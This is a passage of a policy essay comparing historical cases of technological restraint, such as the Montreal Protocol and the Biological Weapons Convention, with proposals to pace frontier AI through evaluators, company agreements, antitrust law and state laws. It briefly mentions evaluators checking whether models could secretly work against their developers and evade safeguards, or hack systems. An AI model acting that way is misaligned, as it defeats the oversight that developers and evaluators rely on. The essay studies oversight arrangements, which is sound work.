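Restraint soon became more expensive. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic recombinant DNA technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, and Herbert Boyer, one of the inventors, co-founded the company Genentech in April 1976. Yi describes how researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing to clone the insulin gene, used a plasmid in early 1977 that the NIH had not yet certified. They continued studying the resulting clones for a time after discovering the breach. An observer in Boyer's laboratory wrote that it seemed "almost chic not to know the NIH rules". Genentech legally avoided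 the strictest rules by building an artificial insulin gene instead of using a natural one. This did not necessarily make the work less safe, because the rules addressed the danger of unknown fragments of natural DNA, which the artificial gene did not contain.

Berg doubts that another Asilomar would work where economic self-interest is strong. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* makes a similar argument about AI, that scientific rivals may be able to restrain themselves but commercial rivals rarely do. The insulin race only partly supports this. Commercial pressure made people careless about the rules, but most of them still depended on NIH money and could not openly ignore the agency.

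### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable chemicals used in refrigerators and aerosol cans, but they damaged the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. In 1987, 24 countries negotiated the Montreal Protocol to cut CFC use, and every member of the United Nations later ratified it. *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy* dates the end of CFCs to 1995 in developed countries and 2010 worldwide. The ozone layer is showing signs of recovery. The treaty is commonly thought to have prevented hundreds of millions of skin cancer cases, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*.

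Governments report the amount of CFCs they produce and trade, and scientists can check the totals by measuring the gases in the air. In 2018 these measurements showed that emissions of one CFC had been rising for several years. Researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell again.

Conditions were unusually good for the Montreal Protocol. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* lists a danger that was easy to explain, strong scientific agreement, reasonable substitutes, and benefits that exceeded the costs for most countries. Some influential states even had reason to act alone, as in Olson's privileged group. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, could expect to sell the replacements. Some economists have therefore argued that the treaty only formalized what countries would have done anyway. But Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact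 of International Environmental Agreements*, compared expected emissions with and without cooperation and concluded that the treaty had a real effect.

### Why some treaties enforce themselves

No world government exists to punish countries that break a treaty or refuse to sign one. Barrett (1999) concludes in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that a treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each country must find it worthwhile to join and comply, given what the others will do.

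Suppose there are ten countries, and giving up CFCs costs a country 3 but benefits all ten, itself included, by 1 each. If all ten do it, each is better off by 7. But a country that joins a treaty to give them up pays 3 and gets back only 1 from its own effort, so it would rather stay out. Suppose the treaty's members also refuse to trade in certain goods with outsiders, and each member's refusal costs an outsider 0.5. Staying out still saves a country 2, but once five others have joined, it loses 2.5 in trade, so every remaining country wants to join. If the members also pay 1 towards a poor country's costs, that country will want to join once three others have.

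The threat of trade restrictions has turned the decision to join the Montreal Protocol from a prisoner's dilemma into something like an assurance game, in which each country prefers to join if enough others do. *Earth stewardship* credits the threat with part of the protocol's success and mentions a proposal to use trade in the same way against free riding on climate agreements.

Such a threat works only if the members would carry it out, and cutting off trade usually hurts both sides. Barrett thinks the Montreal threat was credible mainly because of leakage. If CFC production had moved to countries outside the treaty, it would have undone the members' cuts, so the members had their own reason to stop the trade. When Russia threatened not to comply, the other parties hinted at trade restrictions, and that was enough. Payments to poor countries made the threat fairer, but Barrett argues that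 payments alone do little, because they move the problem to getting rich countries to pay.

Barrett's less encouraging conclusion is that cooperation is often hardest when there is most to gain from it. Free riding is then most tempting, so deterring it takes severe punishments. These punishments also hurt the countries that impose them, so threats to use them are hard to believe. After one country cheats, the rest may prefer to negotiate a new deal than to carry out a punishment that hurts everyone, and a potential cheat can foresee this. Barrett finds that this may make full cooperation impossible to sustain among three or more countries. In *A Theory of International Co-operation*, he finds that a treaty among about 200 countries can enforce itself only if the gains from cooperation are "small".

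Full membership can also hide weak terms. Countries may all sign and comply because the treaty asks so little of them.

### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in March 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of germs and toxins as weapons. More than 180 states have joined, but the convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there.

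President Richard Nixon renounced American biological weapons in 1969, before there was a treaty and without waiting for the Soviet Union. The decision was easier because the United States had nuclear weapons and its officials doubted that germs would be very useful in war.

The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly expanded its own biological weapons programme, much of it under a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992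 that the programme had existed.

Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later said he had assumed the Americans were cheating too, and changed his mind only after visiting their sites in 1991. Earlier visits might have reassured other Soviet officials as well, though some probably wanted the weapons whatever the Americans did. Inspections would also have been difficult, because vaccine factories and weapons factories need much of the same equipment. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system, arguing that it would expose commercial and defence secrets without catching determined cheats.

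The convention did not fail completely, since no government now openly claims a right to biological weapons. The Soviet violation harmed the United States much less than it might have, because the United States still had a nuclear deterrent.

### Cloned and gene-edited babies

Scottish scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, the only lamb born from 277 attempts. Within a year, 19 European countries had signed an agreement against cloning people, and in 2005 the UN General Assembly adopted a nonbinding declaration against it. There is still no credible report of a cloned baby. Cloning a person would endanger the child and offer parents little they cannot get in other ways.

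Editing an embryo's genes is easier, and in November 2018 He Jiankui, a researcher in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. Their father had the virus, but clinics could already safely prevent fathers from passing it on, so the girls bore the risks of editing for very little benefit. A third edited child was born later. A Chinese court found that He and two colleagues had forged ethics documents, and in December 2019 it sentenced him to three years in prison. Several American scientists had known something of his plans, but none had publicly warned about them.

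By 2020, about 75 countries had prohibited starting a pregnancy with a genetically modified embryo, a few of them with exceptions, and no country explicitly allowed it. This restraint may weaken if demand grows. American start-ups began raising money for research on embryo editing in 2025, and in November 2026 participants in a national dialogue in South Africa were still discussing whether heritable editing could become acceptable.

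### What decided each case

The five factors that favor cooperation help explain why the results differed. These ratings are rough judgments, and a historian could reasonably change several of them.

| Case | Trust | Shared gain | Exposure of those who hold back | Advantage from defecting | Shared loss if nobody holds back | Deciding factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene splicing, 1974–76 | High | Moderate | Low | Low at first, then rising | Feared to be high | Low advantage |
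| CFCs | Moderate | High | Low, because of the trade threat | Low, because of substitutes and the trade threat | High | Low advantage |
| Biological weapons | Low | Moderate | Low for nuclear powers | Low to the Americans, high to the Soviet Union | High | Lack of trust |
| Cloned and edited babies | Moderate | Low | Low | Low | Moderate | Low advantage |

Restraint held best where cheating brought little reward. People can reduce that reward, as the negotiators of the Montreal Protocol did with trade measures. None of these cases involved a company or state whose survival was threatened by holding back, so they provide little evidence about whether restraint holds when survival is at stake.

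### How common restraint is

Four famous cases cannot show how often restraint works. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas, in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), argues that restraint is more common than people think. States undertook or considered 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes, and most ended without a bomb. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, but it was never built. Maas had collected about 160 candidate cases, though he said many needed much more investigation.

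His examples have very different causes. English investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them, so the delay was hardly a decision to avoid a danger.

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* uses a stricter test. It looks for people who could have expected substantial value from a technology and gave it up because of harms that would not have fallen directly on them. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists only three investigated cases:

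| Technology | Estimated value forgone |
|---|---|
| Geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate) | $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year |
| Trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test vaccines | $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives during the Covid-19 pandemic |

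Geoengineering tells us little about whether companies will forgo profit, because no company could have collected most of that money. The vaccine trials are closer to AI, since drug companies would have profited from a faster result. But AI Impacts attributes the restraint there partly to ethics boards, which have authority over researchers. If the estimates of lives lost are even roughly right, restraint was also a serious mistake in two of the three cases, which shows that people can misjudge whether restraining a technology is safer than going ahead with it.

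Any count of cases of restraint is subject to selection bias. People forget technologies that nobody built, which makes restraint look rarer than it was. As Maas notes, they may also assume that an abandoned technology could never have worked. But some abandoned technologies were not worth developing, and counting those as restraint makes it look easier than it was.

Suppose people seriously considered 100 dangerous technologies. They built 60, all of them profitable, and abandoned 40, of which only 10 would have been profitable. For a profitable technology such as AI, the relevant rate of restraint is 10 out of 70, or 14%. Someone who counts every abandoned technology gets 40%. Someone who has heard of only 8 of the 40 gets 8 out of 68, or 12%. That is close to 14% only because two large errors, including unprofitable technologies and missing most of the abandoned ones, happen to offset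 each other. Real lists are even harder to use, because Maas and AI Impacts collected cases of restraint without a matching list of cases where restraint failed. Their work is good evidence that restraint is possible, but it doesn't show how likely restraint is.

### How AI compares

| Case | Commercial value | Main actors | Visibility to outsiders | Substitutes | Speed of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
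| Gene splicing, 1974 | Small but growing | Publicly funded laboratories | High once published | Safer experiments | Years |
| CFCs, 1987 | Large | A few big producers, many countries | High, through air measurements | Good | Decades |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | None | States | Very low | Nuclear weapons, for some | Years |
| Cloned and edited babies | Small | Many clinics and laboratories | Low before a birth | Embryo screening | Years |
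| Frontier AI, 2026 | Very large | A few companies, mostly in two countries | High for data centres, low for the work inside | Older or narrower models, for some tasks | Months |

Like the Berg letter, the July statement by AI employees was a warning from the people doing the work. But the biologists stopped before there was an industry, and AI companies are already further into their commercial race than Genentech was in 1977. No single funder has as much power over them as the NIH had over biologists. A seven-month moratorium would also be longer than the usual lead between American developers.

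CFC users needed cold food and working aerosol cans, which other chemicals could provide. Customers of a frontier model want its capability, which is also the source of much of the danger, so a safer but equally capable substitute is harder to find. The Montreal trade threat has a closer counterpart in AI, because frontier AI depends on a very specific supply chain for computing power, which Carlsmith considers a significant source of leverage. By Barrett's test, a threat to withhold chips would be credible only if the countries and companies that make them were willing to lose the sales.

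A large data centre is much easier to find than a secret germ laboratory. But an inspector standing outside cannot tell what the chips are doing, so verifying an AI agreement is a separate problem from finding the data centre. Secrecy is also more rewarding in AI than it was in gene splicing, which makes AI closer to the Soviet bioweapons programme in this respect. Biologists had to publish to get any credit, and He Jiankui had to announce the gene-edited twins, but a company can use a powerful model internally for months without telling anyone.

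AI is easier to restrain in one respect, because fewer actors are involved. Barrett sees a huge difference between games with two players and games with three, so an agreement that only the United States and China had to enforce would avoid some of the difficulties of a treaty among 200 countries. By contrast, any of many laboratories could have edited an embryo. However, one reckless AI developer could endanger everyone, whereas He Jiankui's experiment directly endangered three children.

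Maas is cautious about applying these cases to AI. Some abandoned technologies needed many years of development before they could make money, belonged to a single institution, or disgusted the public. He finds these features weaker or absent in AI, which already makes money at each stage of development.

In all four historical cases, people also gave up something fairly narrow. The biologists stopped two kinds of experiment and carried on with the rest of genetics. The Montreal Protocol removed certain chemicals but let people keep using refrigerators, the weapons convention allows medical research on dangerous germs, and most bans on edited babies still allow scientists to edit ordinary cells. Slowing down frontier AI as a whole would mean giving up much more. These cases give more support to limits on particular practices, such as letting AI systems design their successors without close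 human supervision, as long as developers could still sell most of what they make.

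## Agreements between AI companies

A company that holds back alone has no assurance that its rivals will do the same. An agreement can give it that assurance if the agreement provides a rule clear enough for everyone to recognise a breach, evidence that the other companies are following it, and consequences for breaking it.

Suppose three developers agree that none of them will start a training run on more than 100,000 chips before June. An inspector with access to their data centres tells all three whether anyone has broken the rule. Each company also deposits $2 billion, which it forfeits if the inspector catches it cheating. A company that could make an extra $1 billion by starting early will wait only if it thinks the chance of being caught is above 50%.

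Frontier developers have not publicly agreed to anything this specific. A promise to train models responsibly is much easier to sign because each company can decide what "responsibly" means.

### Amodei's three-step plan

In September 2026, Amodei proposed three steps towards pacing. In the first, every frontier developer would give a team of embedded evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. Anthropic committed to this immediately, and Amodei called on governments to require it of other companies. In the second, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of "unchecked AI progress". In the third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei says the steps need not come in that order.

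The rule set in the second step would rely on evidence from the evaluators. Amodei also limits how much the companies could slow down together. He writes that if they gave up more time than their lead over Chinese developers, Chinese projects would pull ahead. He estimates that this lead is rarely more than a year, so he is not proposing a long delay.

Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, describes the four biggest AI companies as endorsing a slower pace within nine hours, but their leaders' statements commit them to much less. Elon Musk quoted Dario Amodei's essay and wrote "Dario is right". Sam Altman agreed "that we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match the essay's commitment on evaluators. Demis Hassabis said the essay "points towards the right path forward" but that the details needed working through. Only Altman accepted a specific obligation, which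 came from the essay's first step. None of the three named a speed limit or a penalty.

David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, people would know the proposal was a bid for regulatory capture or an election-season trick. A company in a collective action problem would fail this test even if it sincerely wanted a joint slowdown. The test is fairer for the first step, which each company can take alone.

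### What the evaluators can see

A company's rivals cannot see how it trains its models or whether it follows its own safety rules. An evaluator who works inside the company can check both, and could in principle confirm, without revealing trade secrets, that the company is keeping an agreement. Anthropic compares this to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic thinks evaluators need four things: enough expertise to notice when a test is failing, independence from the company they evaluate, access to how it trains and safeguards its models, and freedom to publish.

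On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories, but it cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Reuters had reported that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators published, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, so these terms are better than might have been expected.

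SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, has less freedom because it needs approval to publish. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, will also evaluate Anthropic's models. Anthropic pays Accenture for its work, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess.

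METR has already shown that it will criticise Anthropic. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and found that one section did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its models, and METR thought the sample, questions and framing made the results weak evidence about overall risk. But Anthropic had no obligation to change its plans in response. A company can also train and release a model before a review is finished. METR published its assessments of two sections of the August report on 20 October and 5 November.

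Six people may be too few. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs expects them to spend most of their capacity just keeping up with internal documents, according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. By Trask's count, Anthropic has more than 900 employees for each METR evaluator. The team could still check whether Anthropic followed a narrow rule about the size or date of a training run, but it could hardly vouch for everything the company does.

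### OpenAI's narrower version

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* sets out the terms:

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
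| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no publication of results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to help monitor and correct training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI saying that assessors receive some of the same internal resources as its researchers, including source code and training data. Outside testers normally get much less. But according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI can choose which employees Apollo speaks to and can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. A month earlier, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff.

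Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless it can establish the finding independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. Apollo can say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something, which is a useful protection because readers can draw their own conclusions if OpenAI refuses often.

The most serious gap is that none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Companies that agreed to limit their pace would need this check. thezvi welcomes the assessments, which OpenAI accepted voluntarily, but says they fall well short of Altman's promise of employee-like access. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired agree. One of them, Mikita Balesni, says that in his last week he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access, and that nobody could explain why this was necessary after Altman's public promise.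 The published terms support the three researchers' complaint, though they may resent their former employer.

OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase and plans longer engagements, so the promise could still be kept in later phases. But a short assessment on an agreed subject gives a company time to prepare, and a resident evaluator who can follow up on anything suspicious is harder to prepare for.

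### Why antitrust law matters

An agreement between competitors can also be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a central part of American antitrust law, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements by the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds, such as price fixing and dividing up markets, as illegal per se, so a company accused of price fixing cannot defend itself by arguing that the price was reasonable.

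Shared safety testing would usually fall under the rule of reason. Companies that test one another's models still decide for themselves what to build, when to release it and what to charge, and customers may get better products. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, notes that they tested only models they had already released, perhaps because they feared that sharing unreleased ones would attract regulators' attention.

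A joint pause is riskier because a court could see it as a restriction on output, which is a classic cartel practice. Antitrust law exists partly to stop firms like the ones Olson described from agreeing to produce less, so it deliberately leaves some collective action problems unsolved. The imaginary limit of 100,000 chips would work because it has a clear rule, an inspector and a penalty, but those features would also make it resemble an effective cartel.

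Legal risk can turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs used earlier, a company gets 3 if both companies are careful, 2 if it alone is fast, and 1 if both are fast. If agreeing to be careful carries an expected legal cost of 1.5, the payoff when both are careful falls to 1.5. Each company would then rather be fast even if it fully trusted its rival to be careful, although both would still be better off if both were careful than if both were fast.

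Felstead proposes several ways to reduce this risk. The existing National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge qualifying joint research by the rule of reason, and it can limit damages to the actual loss instead of the usual three times that amount. The act excludes agreements that restrict output, but Congress could amend it to allow temporary, reviewable pauses after a specific danger appears. Without new legislation, regulators could restore the guidelines on collaboration between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024, or companies could ask the Justice Department to review a particular proposal in advance.

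Amodei wanted the government to issue a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that companies did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation to begin safety work. He is probably right about testing, sharing accident reports and giving evaluators access, but Felstead's analysis suggests that companies would take a large legal risk if they agreed to a binding limit on pace without permission. The administration was unsympathetic. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes President Trump calling the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX".

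### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) in a federal court in California. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, making paid subscriptions worth less. They want to represent paid subscribers across the country and are asking for triple damages and an order to stop the alleged conduct, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

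The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. They cite his remark about a waiver as evidence that the companies knew coordination might be illegal, and Altman's refusal to wait for one as evidence that they meant to coordinate anyway. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint relies on public statements and press reports, with no internal documents. The complaint does not claim that the companies' safety concerns are fake. Tom's Hardware reports that the plaintiffs trace the coordination to the July statement.

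Two parts of this case look weak. The plaintiffs have to prove an agreement, and general approval of an essay is poor evidence of one. Their best evidence is a statement by OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. But that work may have been shared safety research, which is much easier to defend than a limit on pace. The plaintiffs also have to prove a loss, but Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 four days after they sued. OpenAI did pause in September, but it did so after an accident of its own, and Section 1 does not prohibit a company from slowing down independently.

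The plaintiffs' stronger argument is that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from a society of engineers, which had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low prices would lead to unsafe work. If frontier developers had actually agreed to limit the pace of AI development, they could not count on winning by showing that the danger was real.

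Antitrust class actions often take years, and a court could dismiss this one for lack of an agreement without deciding whether a real pacing agreement would be legal. While the case is pending, it gives executives a reason to say less about what they are willing to do together, which makes it harder for rivals to trust them.

### Earlier voluntary promises

By August 2024, 16 AI companies had accepted voluntary safety commitments that the Biden administration introduced in 2023, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. These included testing models before release and protecting their weights. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading developers also promised to publish safety frameworks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds.

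The Seoul promise is less strict than it sounds because each company sets its own thresholds and can revise them. OpenAI and Anthropic both published frameworks and later loosened them. They could do so openly because the promise included no penalty.

Even a precise commitment is hard to rely on if outsiders cannot check it. OpenAI promised 20% of its computing resources for safety. Jan Leike, a former head of safety research there, said the company had not kept this promise, and Sam Altman responded by reaffirming it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. Outsiders could not see how OpenAI allocated its computing resources, so they had no good way to tell who was right. An evaluator embedded in the company could have settled the dispute fairly quickly.

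### The White House Accord

The broadest agreement so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all took part. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* gives the document's own title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It is a single page long. According to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company promises to:

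- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that they do not hack into systems in unintended ways;
- give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the controls;
- give an independent committee of its board responsibility for overseeing the process.

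The Accord doesn't limit capabilities or speed, so it raises little of the antitrust risk of a joint pause but also does nothing to stop companies from racing. It improves on the September promises mainly by including Meta and xAI. It also covers training, which the companies' earlier promises to stop mostly left out.

The US AI accord's requirements are only partly clear. Anyone can tell whether a company has hired an auditor, but companies could keep arguing about whether its controls are "robust". Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the agreement creates no common auditor and specifies no single testing method, though the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

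On 3 December, officials and the companies added dates, according to CNA (2026). By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire its outside auditor and announce a process for introducing the controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards, and "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance. These dates make it much easier to notice a company that does nothing. But the first review could happen on the day the standards are due, with an auditor hired a month earlier, so there may be little to assess.

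The Accord gives rivals even less evidence. Each company's auditors report to a committee of its own board, and none of the four promises requires anyone to publish the findings, so a company would learn more about its own safety than about its competitors'. OpenAI says its four assessments support its commitments under the Accord, and some of those assessments will produce public reports, but another signatory could keep all its findings private.

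The text also includes no penalty for breaking the Accord. Trump called it "morally binding" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*) and "self-policing" (Crowell & Moring, 2026, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*). A company that publicly claimed to follow the Accord while ignoring it might still face lawsuits for misleading customers or investors, but hiring an undemanding auditor would probably not break the Accord. The signatories acknowledge that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Such rules could set a minimum standard for the audits and penalties for ignoring their results.

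## Laws within one country or bloc

The White House Accord does not penalize a company that breaks it, and antitrust law may prevent developers from agreeing on anything stricter. A legislature can bind all developers at once. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, an expected penalty of more than 1 for being fast is enough to make a company careful. If a statute imposes that penalty on both companies, neither falls behind by being careful.

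If the statute covers only one of the two companies, that company is careful while its rival is fast. The covered company then gets 0, instead of the 1 it would get with no law. A developer can therefore sincerely want a law that covers everyone and still oppose one that leaves out its main competitor.

A company might also leave a place with strict rules. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, head of a technology trade group, warned that differing state laws could drive some services out of the strictest states. He was mainly worried about smaller businesses. A frontier developer would lose far more by giving up its customers in California, New York and Illinois than by publishing a safety policy.

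Ignorance and delay are harder to avoid. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions, and that AI laws drafted in 2023 or 2024 could easily have created pointless paperwork while missing the main dangers. He adds that Congress can take several years to act, long enough for AI to change completely. Legislators can let an agency update the technical details, but the agency then needs experts, and AI companies can usually pay them more.

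### What the four main laws require

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all require large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The European Union's AI Act applies to general-purpose models on the European market, wherever the developer is based. It sets stricter duties for models that it presumes to carry "systemic risk" because of the computing power used to train them.

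| Law | Developers it covers | Main duties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | All providers; stricter duties above 10²⁵ training operations | Summarise training data and respect copyright; for the largest models, also test, reduce systemic risks, secure the model and report serious incidents | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only with revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on new models, report critical incidents | January 2026 |
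| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Similar to California's, with incident reports within 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Similar to New York's, plus a yearly independent audit | January 2027; audits from January 2028 |

The Illinois audit is the first of its kind in the United States. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes it as a shift from disclosure to independent verification. But an auditor who checks whether a company follows its own framework may find few problems if the framework contains few commitments. Developers must also send Illinois regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

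According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the three state laws are similar enough to form a national standard in practice, because developers offer the same models throughout the country. None of them sets a minimum level of safety or a maximum speed of development.

California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, including for breaking the developer's own framework, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. A company with annual revenue of $500 million earns that in about 18 hours. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million. Fines for several violations could add up, and a finding against a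 company could help people who sue it. Even so, only the European fine is likely to outweigh a large commercial advantage.

California's law was stronger in draft. According to an analysis by the California Assembly, legislators cut the maximum fine from $10 million, made the risk assessments for internal use confidential, and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. A developer might therefore not have to report a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, which injured nobody.

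### Congress and the states

Congress has passed no comparable law. It has been stuck mainly on pre-emption, the use of federal law to override state laws on the same subject. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

President Trump then tried to limit state laws without Congress. His executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge them in court and withheld some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement claiming that federal rules already override conflicting laws such as Colorado's, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports. The privacy group EPIC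 replied that the commission has no power to override state laws. Colorado had already replaced its law with a weaker one in May, possibly influenced by lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department that no court had yet ruled on.

The leading bill in the House of Representatives is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its original version would have barred states from adding obligations on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. An earlier draft would have overridden state laws for three years. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objected to a three-year override because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

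On 19 November Trahan proposed that the bill set minimum standards, so that stricter state laws would remain in force. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), her new version would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models, and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

A federal floor lets states set stricter rules, but it gives companies less reason to support the bill. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that Congress rarely overrides state laws without a federal replacement, and is most likely to override them when an industry fears a growing number of state requirements more than a single federal rule. The laws in California, New York and Illinois have therefore given developers a reason to want a federal law, but under a floor developers would still face different rules in different states.

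Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January. Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 and 67 votes if everyone votes, so they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the administration would veto anything the Democrats passed. The states have more room to act, and the National Governors Association wants them to keep it. But according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*, the governors also agree that the federal government should handle national and international risks, which seem to include catastrophic risks from frontier AI.

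### Amodei's five principles

In his November essay, Amodei proposed five principles for a law that would go well beyond disclosure:

1. **Risk assessment.** Developers would assess a frontier model before training it and before using it internally, as well as before releasing it, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or organisations they license would test models, and officials could block training, internal use or release.
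3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer would have to host them.
4. **Limits on self-improvement.** Developers would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, and a regulator could extend the wait.
5. **Pacing.** The law would limit the computing power that companies spend on new capabilities, or bar models above certain capability levels until they had adequate safeguards. Amodei prefers the second option.

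He wants states to be free to go further in most areas, and wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they obey the new law.

The waiting period would slow a company most if it had largely automated its research. Suppose each new model takes 120 days to build with help from the last one. A 60-day wait lengthens the cycle by half, to 180 days. If automation cuts the building time to 30 days, the same wait triples the cycle to 90 days. However quickly a company could build models, it could add only about six a year to a series in which each model helps build the next.

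The wait does not limit how much each model improves on the last, and older models can stay in use during it. Common Dreams quotes Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI as saying that nothing in the proposal would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating from where it is today". He is probably right about the wait alone. The fifth principle could stop such an acceleration, but only if a regulator set strict limits, and Amodei leaves the numbers to the regulator.

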